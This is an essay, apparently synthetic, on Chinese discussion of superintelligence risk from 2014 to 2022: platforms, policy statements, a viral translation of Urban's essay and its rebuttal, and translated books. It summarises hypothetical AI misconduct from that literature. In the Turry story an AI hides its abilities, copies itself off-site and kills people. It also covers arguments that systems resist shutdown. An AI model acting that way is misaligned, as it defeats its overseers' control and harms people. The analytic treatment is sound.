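# Chinese online discussion of superintelligence risk, 2014–2022

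## The platforms, the period and what counts as official endorsement

Between 2014 and 2022, Chinese internet users read, shared and argued over the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control. They encountered it in translated essays and books, speeches by foreign scientists and businessmen, videos and science fiction. China's top leaders said nothing comparable in public until 2023. Much of the discussion concerned superintelligence (超级智能), a machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

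### Four platforms and a legal duty

China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube throughout these years, and domestic services took their place. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, opened in 2011. New users needed an invitation until 2013, and many early users came from technology companies, finance and universities. The site later attracted a much broader range of users, but it continued to specialise in long answers that argue a case. Readers vote answers up or down, which gives a rough idea of the views they favoured.

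WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, passed a billion monthly users in 2018 and had users of nearly every age and class. Since 2012 it has hosted public accounts (公众号), channels through which a person, magazine or company publishes articles to subscribers. Readers forward these articles to friends and group chats. An essay can spread widely this way and leave no public trace except a reading count, which shows no higher than "100,000+".

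Weibo, which started in 2009, carries short public posts, so it suited headlines and famous people's remarks better than long arguments. Celebrities, journalists, companies and government offices used it alongside several hundred million ordinary people. Bilibili also started in 2009, as a video site for fans of anime, comics and games. Viewers' comments scroll across the picture while a video plays. Most users were in their teens or twenties, and by the late 2010s they were also watching lectures and popular science on the site.

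These companies all had to police what their users posted. In 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules for internet information services with a list of forbidden content, including threats to national security, obscenity and rumours that disturb social order. A provider that finds such content must stop transmitting it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, imposes a similar duty, with penalties ranging from fines to loss of a business licence. Platforms therefore employ their own reviewers and filters, and they have good reason to delete too much rather than too little. Neither the rules nor the law lists AI risk as a forbidden subject. If an article about it stayed online, the platform had seen no need to remove it and no official had forced it to, but this falls well short of official approval.

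### The vocabulary of the debate

The usual Chinese term of the period for a machine with general, human-level ability was strong AI (强人工智能), as opposed to the weak or narrow AI that recognises faces or plays chess. Some writers used it to mean only ability, while others also meant consciousness, so dismissals from these years can be hard to interpret. A scientist who called strong AI impossible may only have meant that machines will never feel anything, which leaves open whether they could outwit people. A rival term, general AI (通用人工智能), later became more common. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, treated it as the most common term when they searched for Chinese statements, and through it they found the Chinese words for existential risk (生存风险) and for alignment (对齐), the work of making an AI system's goals match human ones. Writers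 for a general audience preferred the singularity (奇点), the supposed moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and improves itself faster than people can follow.

Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. Those who think this could happen argue that engineers will specify a system's goal imperfectly, because nobody can write down everything that people care about. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, told the US Senate in 2023, in testimony that Wasil and Durgin quote, that a goal that implies the system's own continued operation amounts to a survival objective. A system could therefore resist correction without malice or consciousness. If it can also improve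 its own design, its abilities may quickly exceed human ones (an "intelligence explosion"), and by the time people notice the flaw in its goal, they may be unable to correct it. At worst, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, the outcome that "extreme risk" refers to. Critics doubt that such machines are possible or near, that a machine would pursue a goal so single-mindedly, or that its designers would fail to notice the flaw in time.

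Chinese writers had a label for warnings about the dangers of AI, "AI threat theory" (人工智能威胁论). It is modelled on "China threat theory" (中国威胁论), which Chinese officials and commentators use to dismiss foreign claims that China's rise is dangerous. The suffix 论, "theory" or "thesis", tends to imply that a fear is held by other people and probably exaggerated. Not everyone who used the label meant it dismissively, but its wording favoured the sceptics.

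### Central statements from 2017 to 2023

Official endorsement here means a statement by China's top leadership or central government that treats the risks of advanced AI as real and in need of management. Both the speaker's rank and the kind of AI matter, but the kind of AI is hard to judge because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. An official who demands *anquan* in AI may be thinking of AI escaping human control, hackers, or forbidden political content.

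| Date | Statement | Issued by | Does it touch advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Perhaps, in one undefined phrase |
| October 2018 | Study session on AI | Politburo | No |
| June 2019 | Governance Principles | Expert committee linked to the science ministry | Yes, in one sentence |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | The same committee | Indirectly: human control over all AI |
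| April 2023 | Meeting on the economy | Politburo | Yes, by name, but without naming the risks |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping and the central government | Indirectly: human control over all AI |

The 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan lists risks to employment, law, privacy and international relations, and calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Its priorities were jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The only phrase close to the subject of superintelligence is a call for international study of "robot alienation". Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI then at Oxford, said on the Future of Life Institute podcast *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) that one could read the phrase as anticipating a conflict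 between human and machine goals. The Chinese word for alienation (异化) gives his reading some support, since it is also the standard translation of Marx's term for the way people's own products come to dominate them. But the evidence is weak, because the phrase is a tiny part of a long plan and the drafters never explained what they meant by it.

A short passage on public opinion in the same plan directs officials to use traditional and new media to spread news of AI's achievements, so that its healthy development becomes "a consensus in all of society". Frightening articles about AI published from July 2017 on therefore went against a stated official preference for good news.

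On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. Days earlier the legislature's Standing Committee had heard a lecture on AI from the scientist Tan Tieniu, according to a notice by the Indian think tank CCAS, *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*. The state news agency Xinhua published a long account of the Politburo session, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Nearly all of it concerns competition, industry and public services. Xi Jinping told officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", which he did not specify, and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also said that China must have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". This fits Sheehan's view that "controllable" in such speeches long referred to national security and sovereign control over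 the technology, rather than to how the systems themselves behave. Gao Wen of Peking University, who gave the Politburo's lecture that day, coauthored a paper on catastrophic risk from general AI three years later, but Xinhua's account does not indicate that he raised the subject in 2018.

The first clear reference to advanced AI came in 2019, from a body below the central government. On 25 May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter. The final principle encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Leading universities, national research institutes and an industry alliance endorsed the principles, and the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast also counted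 the technology companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in the coalition behind them. However, universities, institutes and companies could not speak for the central government.

Three weeks later a more official body issued its own principles. In *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, Liu (2019) reported for the state broadcaster CGTN that an expert committee on AI governance, created by the government that February, had issued eight principles on 17 June. Most deal with matters such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The eighth, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), includes a call to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The word superintelligence, which the Beijing drafters had used in May, does not appear. Still, a government-appointed committee was looking beyond the AI of its day, and its text is the earliest in the table that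 could fairly be called a partial endorsement.

The committee went further on 25 September 2021, when it released norms that include the instruction "Ensure that AI is always under human control" and give people the right to terminate an AI system's operation at any time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published them in English as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Sheehan calls the norms the first hint that specific worries about the most advanced AI were entering policy discussion. But they had no enforcement mechanism or penalties, and they also include an instruction not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks", which both believers and sceptics could cite. The following year, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and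 deepfakes. These required *anquan* evaluations, but Sheehan writes that the evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed on citizens' rights.

The Politburo first took up general AI in late April 2023, at a meeting on the economy. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, quotes and translates the relevant sentence from the readout, which tells officials to attach importance to developing general AI (通用人工智能), build an "innovation ecosystem" for it, and attach importance to preventing risks (重视防范风险). By his account, no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI, and the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mention it. Jiang and Feng wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that China's leaders had "gone public" with their concerns about it. That is a generous reading, since the first two clauses of the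 sentence urge officials to develop general AI. Still, China's most senior leaders had now mentioned general AI and risk together, which they had not done in 2018.

In October 2023 Xi introduced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a statement of China's position on international rules. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text says that research and development bodies should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan points out that this echoes the 2021 norms, so the top leadership had now adopted a line from one ministry's committee. The clause appears in a list with explainability and accurate data, and nothing near it mentions superintelligence or extinction. It is a modest endorsement of concern about extreme risk, but it meets the test for official endorsement on rank and comes close on substance.

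### Why the period ends in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the Politburo's sentence on general AI followed five months later. Sheehan dates the rapid growth of Chinese discussion of AI safety to the first half of 2023. He judges that extreme risk remained on the margins of both technical and policy debate before ChatGPT. After these two events, a Chinese editor with an article on runaway AI could cite the leadership's interest in the subject, and readers could try the technology themselves. Discussion from 2023 onwards reflects both influences. Official attention has also kept growing. Xi spoke of risk again in April 2025, at the first Politburo study session on AI since 2018 (Georgetown centre, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about loss of control in a new plan for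 technical standards (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

The 2022 cut-off is open to dispute. General talk of safe and controllable AI goes back to 2017, and a strict reader could date the first endorsement to September 2021, or even to June 2019. The argument for 2022 depends on rank, because an advisory committee had spoken by then but the leadership had not. An earlier cut-off would not affect some of the largest waves of public interest, around a viral essay in 2015 and the Go victories of the program AlphaGo in 2016 and the spring of 2017, since these came before every statement in the table.

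Evidence from before 2023 can help show whether Chinese writers care about the danger of advanced AI or have merely noticed that the leadership now permits, or rewards, the topic. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, recently collected more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays relevant to AI safety. It found many of the summaries urgent and credible, but such coverage alone cannot reveal the writers' motives. If extreme-risk talk already flourished while the leadership was silent, the later talk cannot simply be a response to official approval.

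Few people outside China were following this discussion at the time. Ding said in 2019 that hardly anyone had noticed a well-known Chinese computer scientist's warning about strong AI until Ding and his colleagues went looking, and he suspected there was more to find. Early examples would not prove that the concern originated in China, because much of the early material came from foreign authors. Chinese readers may have been repeating ideas from California or Oxford rather than Beijing.

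## A viral translation in 2015 and a scientist's rebuttal

Tim Urban, an American who writes and illustrates the blog Wait But Why for a general audience, published the first part of *The AI Revolution* on 22 January 2015 and the second soon afterwards. A Chinese translation appeared in February and went viral on WeChat as 《人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲》, roughly "AI Reaches the Singularity: The Strongest Argument, in Three Parts".

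These details about the translation come from William Wang (王威廉), then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, who attacked the essay that June in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, a professional society. In *奇点理论* (2015) ("Singularity Theory") he writes that the translation circulated widely and astonished ordinary readers, and gives no reading figures. As a critic, he had some reason to exaggerate its popularity, but a magazine for computer professionals is unlikely to have given four pages to a blog post that few people had read.

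The essay was popular in English too. A reader who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *The AI Revolution*, counted 22,000 shares of Part 1 on social media by the day Part 2 appeared. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, corrected many details but generally agreed with Urban, and thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in years. In the same month as Wang's attack, Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended the essay on the Future of Life Institute's website as "a perfect primer for the layperson". Chinese readers therefore received, within weeks, the same essay that people abroad who worried about AI were giving to beginners.

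The Chinese title changed the emphasis. Urban found the word "singularity" confusing and said he would not use it much, and he did not claim that AI had reached the singularity.

### From accelerating progress to the handwriting machine

In Part 1, which Gizmodo republished, Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015. The man might die of shock at cars, phones and live broadcasts, while a man brought from 1500 to 1750 would only be surprised. The story illustrates what Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, calls the law of accelerating returns: more advanced societies progress faster because they have better knowledge and tools. Kurzweil estimates that progress in 2000 was five times as fast as the twentieth-century average, and that the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. There is no agreed unit of progress, so these numbers are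 closer to illustrations than measurements. Urban nevertheless concludes that people who judge the next thirty years by the last thirty greatly underestimate how much will change.

Urban then sorts AI into three levels: narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. He takes his definition of superintelligence from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Only narrow AI existed in 2015, and Urban admits that general AI will be very hard to build, mainly because computers struggle with things that people find easy. A computer could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly but could not understand a picture book for six-year-olds.

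Urban expects general AI to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each round of self-improvement can take less time than the last. He pictures intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees just below humans. A chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper or even understand that people built one. In his view, we would be equally unable to understand a machine two steps above us, and by then it might be climbing a step every few hours.

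The idea of a single staircase still has critics in China. Yang (2025) argues in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* that the path from narrow AI to superintelligence is not fully continuous. He places one of the breaks at the point where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent.

Urban takes his dates mainly from a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked hundreds of AI experts when machines would match human intelligence.

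| Question put to the experts | Answer |
|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of human-level AI (median) | 2022 |
| Year with a 50% chance (median) | 2040 |
| Year with a 90% chance (median) | 2075 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI (median) | 10% |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it (median) | 75% |
| Chance that the effect on humanity is good or extremely good (mean) | 52% |
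| Chance that it is bad or extremely bad (mean) | 31% |

Urban guesses a gap of twenty years from the two answers about superintelligence, which puts its arrival in 2060. He thinks it will probably push humanity into one of two permanent conditions, immortality or extinction. For immortality he draws on Kurzweil, who expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to repair ageing bodies and people eventually to merge with machines. He takes the case for extinction largely from Bostrom, and he recommends Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the most rigorous account of the dangers.

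Urban explains the danger through a story. A small company builds Turry, a machine with a robotic arm that writes "We love our customers" on cards. Its only goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it. Turry learns to improve its own methods, and one day it asks for samples of casual English. The engineers break a company rule by connecting it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth dies within a day, and Turry starts turning the planet into paper, pens and copies of itself.

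Turry's goal never changes, and it never becomes evil. Urban takes from Bostrom the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a brilliant machine may still have no goal except producing handwritten notes. Turry has reason to kill people because they could switch it off or rewrite its goal, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. It hides its abilities while it is still weak so that its engineers don't become alarmed and take precautions. Better instructions might not help, since a machine told to make people happy could put electrodes in their brains, and one told to end hunger could kill everyone who might go hungry. Urban thinks careful researchers might eventually find a safe goal, but he fears that companies and governments racing one another will build superintelligence first.

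The argument has weak points that a critic could have used. Turry becomes superintelligent within weeks or months, but the median expert in Urban's own survey gave a 10% chance that the transition would take two years or less. The killing also depends on self-replicating nanobots. Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined "gray goo" for runaway nanobots that consume all life, told Urban that this related scare story "belongs with the zombies". A machine that improved more slowly and had ordinary weapons would have the same reasons to resist its owners, but people would have more time to notice.

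### Wang's case against the singularity

Wang begins by noting that Urban has a bachelor's degree in political science and published the essay on a blog that promotes his business. He also complains of hand-drawn charts without sources or real data, and of alarming terms such as "time travel" and "super AI" (超人工智能). He is right about at least one chart, since Urban concedes in a footnote that his staircase of animals is not based on numerical data. But Urban uses time travel only to make a point about progress.

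Wang's main charge is that singularity theory is not science. The US National Academy of Sciences defines a scientific theory as a well-supported explanation of some part of the natural world that draws on facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Wang finds none of this in singularity theory. He says it has no rigorous mathematical statement or proof, no testable measure and no repeatable experiments, and proposes no actual technology. He traces it to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, after which the human era would end. Kurzweil turned this into a doctrine in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Wang says mainstream AI researchers never accepted the theory and nobody does research on it.

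Much of the article is about Kurzweil himself. Wang searched the paper archive of the main international AI association and found nothing by him. A second database held only a few pieces from the previous twenty years, none with technical substance. Wang credits researchers at Bell Labs, IBM and Carnegie Mellon with the advances in speech technology that Kurzweil claims as his own. He also sees a commercial motive, since Kurzweil wrote that he took 250 pills a day to live until the singularity, and sold longevity supplements to his followers. Wang draws on a 2010 CBS article to accuse him of exploiting people's fears of death and of destructive machines, and of using celebrities and credulous journalists in place of evidence.

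Wang then argues that the state of AI gives people no reason to fear for their safety, calling worry "completely unnecessary" (完全没必要担心). Speech recognition made many errors with children, old people and strong regional accents. Translation between Spanish and English had made some progress, but translation from Chinese or Arabic into English was mediocre. Deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, had improved speech and image recognition but had produced no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. He includes a photograph of a sign with "Translate server error" as its English translation, and suggests that people who wonder whether robots will outsmart or destroy humanity within ten years will keep seeing scenes like this.

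He acknowledges that AI has effects worth studying, and cites work on privacy, law and the economy, as well as a hundred-year study of AI that Eric Horvitz, a former president of the same association, had proposed at Stanford. But he writes that many researchers have the opposite worry from the public, that their systems barely deserve to be called intelligent.

### Where the reply works and where it fails

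Wang's scepticism about dates has held up fairly well. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without a superintelligence. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, are still in the future, and the curve he derives them from is hard to measure. But Wang overstates his case when he says the theory offers nothing to test. Kurzweil's dates can be tested, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet him $20,000 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2029.

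Wang's attack on Kurzweil's credentials is less convincing. Urban credits Kurzweil with the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition product, which is a smaller claim than inventing speech recognition. Urban also credits him with the first flatbed scanner, a claim Wang leaves readers to check, citing lack of space. Wang states that nobody in industry had heard of any contribution by Kurzweil, which is hard to reconcile with Google making him a director of engineering in 2012.

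Kurzweil's reputation has little bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence. Urban presents him as the leading optimist, who devotes about 20 of his book's more than 700 pages to possible dangers. Wang never mentions Bostrom or Turry. He cites Urban's essay by the title of Part 1 and treats the question of whether the godlike machine will be kind as its conclusion, though Urban tries to answer that question in Part 2. Wang may have read mainly the first part, or he may have concluded from the WeChat title that the whole essay was Kurzweil's doctrine.

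Wang comes closest to the question of control when he closes with Justine Cassell's joke that nobody need fear the robots because their batteries will be flat in twenty minutes. Cassell is a specialist in conversational machines. Urban had already discussed this objection. Turry copies parts of its code to outside servers before the engineers disconnect it, and a superintelligence would expect people to try to unplug it. There were good reasons in 2015 to doubt that any machine could do this, but Wang does not give them.

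Wang's demand for rigour is harder to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk whom Urban quotes, acknowledged that his own work fell short of it. In *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, the Chinese version of a paper on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) says that almost no technical literature discusses the subject and that he must argue from his own views. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) noted that hardly any scholarly publications systematically develop the case against existential risk either. Nobody can run experiments on a machine that does not exist, so Wang's standard would also exclude his own assurance that people need not worry.

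Wang's argument from the weakness of AI systems at the time has held up worst. ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命* is a Japanese version of Urban's essay that its publisher produced with ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL. Wang had also quoted Eduard Hovy, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who asked what the word "bought" means to a computer in the sentence "Xiao Ming bought a car". Current chatbots can explain the word at length, although philosophers still dispute whether they understand it. Deep learning has since spread into mathematics, programming and planning, where Wang had seen no breakthrough. Humanity survived his ten years, which ended in 2025, but that does not refute Urban, whose median date for human-level AI was 2040.

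Urban's essay has dated too. In his story, every AI company keeps self-learning systems off the internet, but companies now routinely connect their models to it. He also assumes that programmers write a machine's goal into it. Today's language models acquire most of their behaviour from training data, which makes a single-minded machine like the story's note-writer less likely but also makes it harder to know what goals a system has.

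Wang's picture of a profession united against the singularity also soon became outdated. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报) published *奇点降临* (2016) ("The Singularity Arrives"). The article calls the hype around the singularity feverish, but then defines the true singularity as the moment when a program can produce a more powerful one, and claims that deep learning had come close to this point or passed it. That was an exaggeration, since AlphaGo improved its play without designing a successor. Still, a scientific journal had printed a version of the idea that Wang called junk science. In 2024, Wasil and Durgin described the Chinese scholars who voiced concern about existential risk as an influential minority.

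In 2015 the dispute was mostly between popular writing and professional science, and Americans were having it too. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) set researchers against famous people who worried about AI in much the same way. Urban mentions Iran and North Korea in passing as states that might misuse a superintelligence, but neither he nor Wang appeals to Communist Party policy or to rivalry between China and the United States. Wang thought the essay was frightening the public with bad science. He did not cite Chinese rules against rumours that disturb social order, though they would have been an obvious argument against it, and he did not ask anyone to take the translation down.

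## Western books on AI risk in Chinese translation

In 2015, the year Urban's essay went viral in China, CITIC Press published a Chinese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which makes a fuller argument than the essay. The press belongs to CITIC Group, a state-owned conglomerate. At least five more Western books that discuss the dangers of advanced AI came out in Chinese by the end of 2020, and CITIC Press published three of them.

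| Author | Original title and year | Chinese title | Mainland publisher | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | *Superintelligence* (2014) | 超级智能 | CITIC Press | 2015 |
| James Barrat | *Our Final Invention* (2013) | 我们最后的发明 | Publishing House of Electronics Industry | 2016 |
| Murray Shanahan | *The Technological Singularity* (2015) | 技术奇点 | CITIC Press | 2016 |
| Yuval Noah Harari | *Homo Deus* (2016 in English) | 未来简史 | CITIC Press | 2017 |
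| Max Tegmark | *Life 3.0* (2017) | 生命3.0 | Zhejiang Education Publishing House | 2018 |
| Stuart Russell | *Human Compatible* (2019) | AI新生 | CITIC Press | 2020 |

Bostrom's book had the most famous supporters. The website of his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford carried recommendations of the English edition from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought every intelligent person should read it. The state press publicized the book by Shanahan, a British AI researcher. China Daily's *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (2016) drew on an interview with him in Beijing and mentioned "possible threats" alongside the benefits of machines that surpass people. Shanahan said the singularity might never come.

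### What the books argue

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts from a comparison with gorillas, which the Oxford Martin School quotes in its 2014 announcement of the book. The survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and our survival could likewise come to depend on a superintelligence. Our one advantage is that we make the first move.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* outlines his reasoning as separate claims. Two are familiar from Urban's story of Turry: a machine's ability does not determine its goals, and machines with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. Another is that an early superintelligence would be able to take control of any resource on Earth, including people. None of the claims requires the machine to be conscious, which matters for how one Shanghai audience heard the subject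 discussed in 2017.

Barrat, a documentary film-maker, covers similar ground from a journalist's perspective. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explores a range of good and bad futures. The Future of Life Institute's page on his book *Life 3.0* quotes a passage in which he expects machines smarter than us in every way to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

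Wang's objection to Kurzweil is harder to apply to Russell, who is a computer scientist at Berkeley and coauthor of a standard AI textbook. He thinks the field was wrong to define success as getting better at achieving fixed goals that people specify. He instead proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are.

A small calculation shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm. If it acts at once, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner stop a harmful plan, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it has a reason not to disable its off switch. But this reason holds only if the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, which may be difficult when the machine is much cleverer.

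Harari, an Israeli historian, writes less about engineering mistakes. He expects people to hand over more and more decisions to algorithms. Hesketh, in *A Big History of the Future*, summarises the outcome Harari expects as most humans forming a "useless class" under algorithms that are highly intelligent but not conscious.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (危崖 in Chinese) came later and covers more than AI. According to EA Forum's *The Precipice* page, it appeared in English in March 2020 and dates humanity's period of heightened danger from the first atomic test. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, ranks AI as the largest risk of the coming century. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) mentions a long review of the book in the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper. The report also found that the Chinese term for existential risk appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign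 research, which have themselves been infrequent.

Chinese authors who used similar terms did not always mean the same thing by them. In 2016 *Science & Technology Review* recommended a Chinese book called 智能爆炸 ("Intelligence Explosion"), which China Machine Press had published in October 2015. The title is also the Chinese term for runaway self-improvement, but Wang Hanhua, Liu Xingliang and Zhang Xiaoping wrote mainly about China's boom in smart technology. They predicted that machines would become more human and that people would become more machine-like as they depended on their gadgets, until the two merged into a "new humanity". Their prediction did not involve people losing control to a hostile or indifferent system.

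### How a foreign book gets published

A book has to go through one of China's nearly 600 approved publishing houses, each of which answers to a supervising state or Party body, whereas anyone with a WeChat public account can post a translated essay within minutes. Private companies may not publish books on their own, but they can commission, edit and market a title that an approved house issues. For example, Cheers, a private company, prepared the Chinese edition of *Life 3.0*, and Zhejiang Education Publishing House issued it.

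A publisher usually buys the Chinese-language rights to a foreign book because it expects the book to sell. It registers the rights contract with the copyright authorities, hires a translator, and includes the title in the publishing plan it submits to its supervisors. Editors at three levels then review the manuscript: the editor responsible for the book, the head of the department, and the editor-in-chief or a deputy. They correct mistakes and look for content that the State Council's publishing regulations forbid, such as state secrets or material that disturbs social order. Some subjects, including Party leaders, religion and ethnic relations, need clearance from the authorities in advance, but AI does not.

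The publisher also needs a book number (书号), or ISBN, to sell the book legally. The authorities allocate these numbers title by title, which lets them pressure publishers. A government agency allocated them until 2018, when the Party's Central Propaganda Department took over the supervision of publishing. Russell's book therefore came out under a stricter arrangement than Bostrom's.

A published translation is therefore stronger evidence of tolerance than a surviving web post. A post may stay up because no reviewer noticed it, but several editors read a book before it goes on sale, and their employer can lose money or its licence if they misjudge it. CITIC also kept returning to the subject over five years, which it is unlikely to have done if *Superintelligence* had caused it trouble. Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a global risk is weaker evidence, because its Chinese version is on the website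 of the American institute where he works, and no Chinese editor or official had to approve it.

Officials do not read every manuscript before they issue a book number, so publication is mainly evidence that the publisher judged the text safe. Receiving a number also does not mean that officials agree with the author.

### Cuts and changes

Censors may also tolerate only part of a book. Chinese publishers sometimes remove passages that could cause them trouble. In 2003, the mainland publisher of Hillary Clinton's memoir *Living History* cut or softened several passages about China without her consent. The books on AI also contain material that an editor might be tempted to cut. Bostrom discusses a "singleton", a single authority that makes the final decisions for the whole world. One of Tegmark's scenarios, named after Orwell's *1984*, is a surveillance state that bans research into superintelligence.

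No cuts are known in the six translations, but nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison with the originals. A reader could, for example, compare the mainland text of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a separate edition in traditional characters, titled 超智慧, which the Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong links to from its listing for the book.

The little evidence there is concerns other works. A reader's notes on Douban, a site where users review books and films, excerpt Harari's later book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (今日简史), including the remark that a government that controls the media prevents citizens from seeing the truth. If the reader copied this from the mainland edition, CITIC published a general criticism of media control, though the excerpts don't show what an editor may have removed.

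AI Frontiers compared some recent web translations with the originals. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published nearly all of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". These edits removed the references to China but kept the warnings about AI. If book editors had similar priorities, any cuts in the six books would probably concern China or politics and leave the argument about superintelligence intact, though this is an inference from later and less regulated texts.

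### How many people read them

Chinese publishers seldom disclose print runs, so the reach of most of these books is hard to measure. Harari was the best known of these writers. His first bestseller, *Sapiens*, had made him famous in China before *Homo Deus* appeared. Tong (2016) reported in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that CITIC's edition of *Sapiens* had a rating of 9.3 out of 10 on Douban and had won the National Library's Wenjin book prize for 2015. She described Harari as a man who feared the human era might be ending and thought it dangerous to leave the future to biologists and engineers.

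*赫拉利新作《智人之上》聚焦人工智能对人类的威胁*, a September 2024 Chinese newspaper feature on Harari's next book about AI, counts *Homo Deus* among his "phenomenal" bestsellers. Its figure of 46 million copies covers all his books in every language. Sichuan University's library holds *Homo Deus* at all four of its sites, which suggests the library expected demand well beyond one department.

These figures overstate how many people read about loss of control. *Sapiens* is mostly about the past, and *Homo Deus* also covers immortality, happiness and the future of liberalism. Bostrom's book is entirely about superintelligence, but it is a demanding work of philosophy and probably had far fewer readers. Harari and Bostrom also reached a wider public indirectly, through WeChat articles that cited them on the dangers of AI.

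### A Shanghai audience asks about Harari

On 8 July 2017 Wenhui Bao, a newspaper in a media group under Shanghai's Party committee, held a public lecture and panel on AI that more than 300 people attended. It printed the panel discussion on 18 July, and Wenhui Bao (2017) carried the lecture and the audience's questions the next day, just before the State Council published its AI plan. The event was about AI in general, and Harari came up only because an audience member asked about him.

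Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, gave the lecture. He asked whether the Judgment Day of the *Terminator* films was approaching and answered that AI was still far too weak. He said a computer could solve equations but would fail at a children's word puzzle, such as working out how many chickens and rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. Chatbots now solve such puzzles easily. His list of risks included loss of control, but by this he meant drones and driverless cars that malfunction or are hacked.

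On the panel, Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued that mass unemployment would destabilise society irreversibly and that AI might eventually destroy humanity. Lin Longnian, a brain scientist at East China Normal University, replied that this was not certain, giving a 50% chance that humans would wipe out AI and a 50% chance that AI would wipe out humans. Jiang asked why anyone would build such machines on those odds. Lin answered that American and British scientists would continue anyway, and that if China stopped, it would again be backward and at the mercy of others. Jiang partly agreed. He put AI among the controversial technologies that a country now has no choice but to develop, and said China should approach military AI as it had once approached the atomic bomb.

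He still thought his colleagues should decide about the danger before going ahead. He compared them to people raising a tiger and telling themselves that it was too small to eat anyone. Wei admitted that while a risk is small or controllable, researchers think more about whether something is possible. But he said they might have to slow down or stop once they began to simulate human consciousness. Lin instead expected countries to invest heavily in conscious robots.

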